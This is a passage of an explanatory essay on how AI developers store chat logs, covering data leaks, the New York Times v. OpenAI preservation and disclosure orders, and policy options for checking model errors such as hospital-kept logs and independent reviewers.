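### Leaks, misuse by staff and government demands

Stored conversations can leak. In October 2026, the security news site Cybernews found that 302.ai, a third-party AI service, had exposed 17.6 million files, including private chats and business documents (Abdullahi, 2026, *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files*). According to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026), more than 144,000 of the files were chat logs containing personal information, though nobody had confirmed that criminals took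 any files.

The largest developers' products have security flaws too. Until 26 October 2026, an attacker could steal a ChatGPT user's private messages by getting the user to open a link to a shared conversation, according to InternetUA's *ChatGPT міг злити приватні чати через одне посилання* (2026). The researchers who found the flaw tested it only on their own accounts, and OpenAI paid them $5,000. Deleting old chats would presumably have reduced what an attacker could steal.

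The security firm Dragos ran a more systematic test from July to November 2026, when HD Moore and his team put about two million fake secrets, such as passwords and access keys, into prompts. They sent each secret once, to one provider, and controlled the systems where a thief would try to use it. The test exposed breaches that three providers hadn't known about, as well as resellers that logged prompts, according to Faisal's *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (2026). Attackers used some secrets from prompts that had carried a zero-retention flag, according to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026). Without such traps, an ordinary customer would struggle to discover that a provider had broken its promise to store nothing.

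None of these incidents involved a developer's own reviewers. Outsiders can't easily measure the risk that reviewers will misuse their access, because an employee who looks up a former partner's chats may leave no trace outside the company. Anthropic logs staff access to the data it stores under its 30-day rule, but the log helps only if somebody else checks it.

Governments can also demand the data a developer keeps, including by serving a warrant for stored prompts, whether or not the developer stored them for safety. Forrester pointed out that Anthropic's 30-day retention period matches the period in a White House executive order on sharing new models with the government, and said that safety monitoring and "potential government visibility" had moved closer together. The match is weak evidence of a connection, because the order covers unreleased models, not customers' prompts.

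### *The New York Times* v. OpenAI

A copyright lawsuit has shown how much power courts can have over stored chats. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft on 27 December 2023 over their use of its articles to build AI models. The *Times* and other publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence of how it used their work, and in January 2025 they complained that OpenAI was deleting some of the logs.

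Magistrate Judge Ona Wang at first refused to make OpenAI keep everything, and asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI hadn't answered to her satisfaction by 13 May, when she ordered it to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user requested their deletion or a privacy law required it (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*).

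OpenAI replied that it already had tens of billions of conversations, so the deleted ones could add little. Wang rejected this argument on 16 May. She had earlier described a hypothetical user who got around the newspaper's paywall with ChatGPT, heard about the lawsuit and asked OpenAI to delete the chats. If many people did that, the remaining chats would make copying look rarer than it was. A developer has the same problem when it estimates an error rate from the chats that users let it keep.

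At a hearing on 27 May, Wang stressed that the order was "not forever" and that the data wouldn't become public, according to Bloomberg's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025). District Judge Sidney Stein left the order in place on 26 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reported that he thought it was permissible to infer that some users delete chats because they are infringing copyright.

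The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and ordinary API customers, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). It also didn't affect API customers with zero data retention (ZDR), because OpenAI had no content of theirs to preserve. If a lawyer deleted a confidential chat from a Plus account that summer, OpenAI still kept it, but it would have had no copy if the lawyer had used a ZDR service.

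OpenAI put the preserved chats in a separate system, where a small legal and security team could use them only to meet legal obligations. Keeping the chats therefore reduced users' privacy without helping engineers find errors.

On 9 October 2025, Wang approved an agreement that ended OpenAI's duty to preserve new data as of 26 September. The agreement excluded requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, but OpenAI had to keep preserving data from selected accounts, according to Maatman, Donoho and Ryan in *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*. OpenAI also had to keep the logs it had already set aside, which it described later that month as limited user data from April to September 2025.

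By then the two sides were also disputing which logs the publishers could see. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, the *Times* had first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. In July 2025 the publishers asked for 120 million, and OpenAI offered 20 million with personal details removed. The publishers accepted, but in October OpenAI proposed to search the sample on its own and hand over only conversations that involved their work. The sample covered December 2022 to November 2024, according to Anderson Kill's *Special Edition* (2025).

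On 7 November, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million ChatGPT logs. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reported that she refused to reconsider on 2 December. OpenAI argued that 99.99% of the logs had nothing to do with the case, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs*. That would leave 2,000 relevant conversations. But Wang considered the others potentially relevant to OpenAI's defence that its copying was "fair use", which US copyright law allows. Calculating how often ChatGPT copies articles also requires the logs in which it doesn't.

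Stein upheld the decision on 5 January 2026, finding Wang's rulings "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law" (ABA Journal, *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*). OpenAI had compared the logs to secretly recorded phone calls, but Stein found the logs different because ChatGPT's users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily, according to National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). He also held that Wang didn't have to choose the least burdensome method of disclosure.

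OpenAI says it complied, using access controls meant to stop the *Times* from copying or printing irrelevant chats. It also complains that Wang and the *Times* relied on Anthropic's willingness to produce five million of its own users' conversations in litigation.

On 9 March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it began filtering out copies of protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) reported that these logs were "recently discovered" and that Wang left the privacy safeguards to a confidential settlement conference.

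In July the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for withholding and destroying evidence. They accused it of deleting logs and of hiding for two years that it had tools to search for their work in its training data and ChatGPT's answers, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false," according to the Associated Press's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). As of 2 November, the court had not ruled on fair use, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

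### Can privacy make a model safer?

Tetali, the OpenAI engineer who proposed technical checks on monitoring software, argues that better privacy can also improve safety. It might do so by making people more candid. A patient who hides how much he drinks because he fears someone will read the chat may get worse advice about a painkiller.

There is little evidence that privacy makes people more candid. Stein's inference about deleted chats suggests that people react to the risk of someone reading them, but it concerns what they remove afterwards, not what they hold back. From June 2025, users could read on OpenAI's website that it was keeping even deleted chats under the preservation order, so the company could have checked whether they began to say less about their health. Its public accounts of the case don't mention doing so. Greater privacy might also make people with bad intentions more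 candid, which helps only if an automated check is still running.

There is better evidence that storage rules affect which tools careful institutions adopt, since Anthropic's 30-day storage rule put many businesses off Claude Fable 5. It is less clear that such refusals lead to unsupervised use, because a company that rejects Fable 5 can choose an older Claude model under zero data retention, where classifiers still check each request.

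The risk is greater when an institution doesn't give its staff an AI tool. National Law Review warns that employees may use consumer chatbots for work without their employer controlling the storage settings or knowing what they submitted. Stanford, by contrast, has its own tool and logs, so it can check the summaries its doctors receive.

If a strict storage rule made a hospital abandon a tool like Stanford's, and its doctors started pasting notes into personal accounts instead, the developer might see more conversations. But the hospital could no longer check the summaries, and the developer would have no patient records to check them against.

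### Who gains from not knowing

Customers who dislike being monitored can switch to a developer that stores less data, a risk Anthropic acknowledged when it defended its 30-day rule. A law that applied to every developer would remove this competitive disadvantage, although customers could still run an open-weight model on their own machines.

Developers may also benefit legally from storing less. Stored logs can become evidence, and a developer that studied its errors could create a record of dangers it knew about and didn't fix. Under the safety laws, a duty to report may also begin only when the developer learns of an incident.

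But the *Times* case shows that a lack of records can also hurt a developer legally. Judges may suspect a company that keeps deleting data after it has been sued, and Maatman and colleagues advise companies in that position to set the disputed data aside instead. Logs can also help the defence, as both judges observed about fair use. If a developer were accused of giving out a lethal dose, the transcript might show that its model had given the correct one. Storing little data mainly helps a company legally if it decided to do so before any dispute, and ZDR makes that decision easy to defend because the customer asked for it.

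Zero data retention leaves much of the investigation to the customer. Forrester advises companies to add their own safeguards to Anthropic's, check a model's output before software acts on it, and negotiate contract terms on logging and storage. It also expects "triage fatigue" among security teams, because AI is finding software flaws faster than people can deal with them. Those teams probably won't want to check medical summaries as well, and most aren't qualified to do so.

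Checking a model's outputs takes a lot of staff time. If a clinician needs five minutes per summary, a hospital that generates 200 a day would need almost 17 hours a day to check them all. Checking a random 5% would take 50 minutes a day. If the hospital found no dangerous errors in a year of these checks, it could rule out a dangerous-error rate above about 1 in 1,200. A university hospital or a large bank probably has the staff for this, but a practice with four doctors or a small law firm probably doesn't.

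### Ways to widen access

Companies, lawmakers and courts have proposed or tried several ways to expand access. The approaches differ in who can see the records and what a leak would expose.

| Option | Who proposes or uses it | What it reveals | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short storage by the developer | Anthropic, for its most capable models | Repeated attacks, and errors reported within a month | All content, for 30 days |
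| Access after an incident | OpenAI, through Safety Retention | What the customer's users do next | Flagged content only |
| Customer-held logs with a duty to report | The EU's AI Act, for high-risk systems | Errors that the customer notices, with their consequences | The customer's own store, and whatever it reports |
| Independent reviewers | Anthropic's research pilot | Patterns, including embarrassing ones | Aggregate results, or a sample if reviewers read the chats |
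| Rules scaled to the model or the use | Anthropic, by capability; the AI Act, by use | More about the cases judged most dangerous | Often the most sensitive records |

Storing data for a short time helps against attackers but is poorly suited to finding errors that take months to surface. Keeping it longer would let developers catch more of these errors, but would also leave more data that thieves could steal and courts could demand.

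Access after an incident exposes much less data, but usually begins too late to explain the first failure. Controls that pause deletion for one user, region or product could help. Maatman and colleagues advise companies to build them with lawsuits in mind, but when a doctor reports a bad summary, a hospital could use the same control to save the prompt before it expires. This would work only if the developer had stored the prompt, so it doesn't help ZDR customers.

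Customer-held logs are better suited to output errors, because the hospital can compare the prompt, the answer and the patient's outcome. The hospital would need to keep the actual prompts, which the AI Act doesn't clearly require, and report errors that fall short of a serious incident. Its reports would need enough detail for the developer to compare errors across hospitals. "The summary omitted a drug that the record listed by brand name" would be much more useful than "omission", and would rarely identify anyone. A hospital may still prefer not to report a mistake that a patient could sue over.

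Independent reviewers could reduce that problem and make it harder for a developer to overlook its own failures. OpenAI offered to search the 20 million logs itself, but National Law Review notes that the publishers couldn't have checked whether it had found everything. The same objection applies when a developer searches its records for errors and publishes only the result. The court addressed this with a de-identified sample and restricted access, and medical reviewers could work under similar conditions. They might need stronger protections, because a rare illness can identify a patient even after their name is removed.

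Rules could also depend on the model or on what people do with it. Forrester wants companies to put suppliers that use Fable 5 in a stricter risk category, which follows Anthropic in focusing on capability. That focus makes sense for cyberattacks. For output errors, it would cover Fable 5 when it gives crossword hints but not an older model that writes discharge summaries, so the AI Act's emphasis on use is more sensible.

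The uses with the highest stakes also produce the records that people most want to protect, so a rule for hospitals should first make sure that someone, not necessarily the developer, keeps the evidence. A large hospital could keep its own prompts and answers, report failures, and let an independent reviewer open the disputed cases. For a four-doctor practice, the company that sells the summary tool is probably best placed to check the summaries, because it can spread the cost over hundreds of practices and compare their cases. But it would be judging its own product, which is a good reason to have an outsider check a sample of its work.
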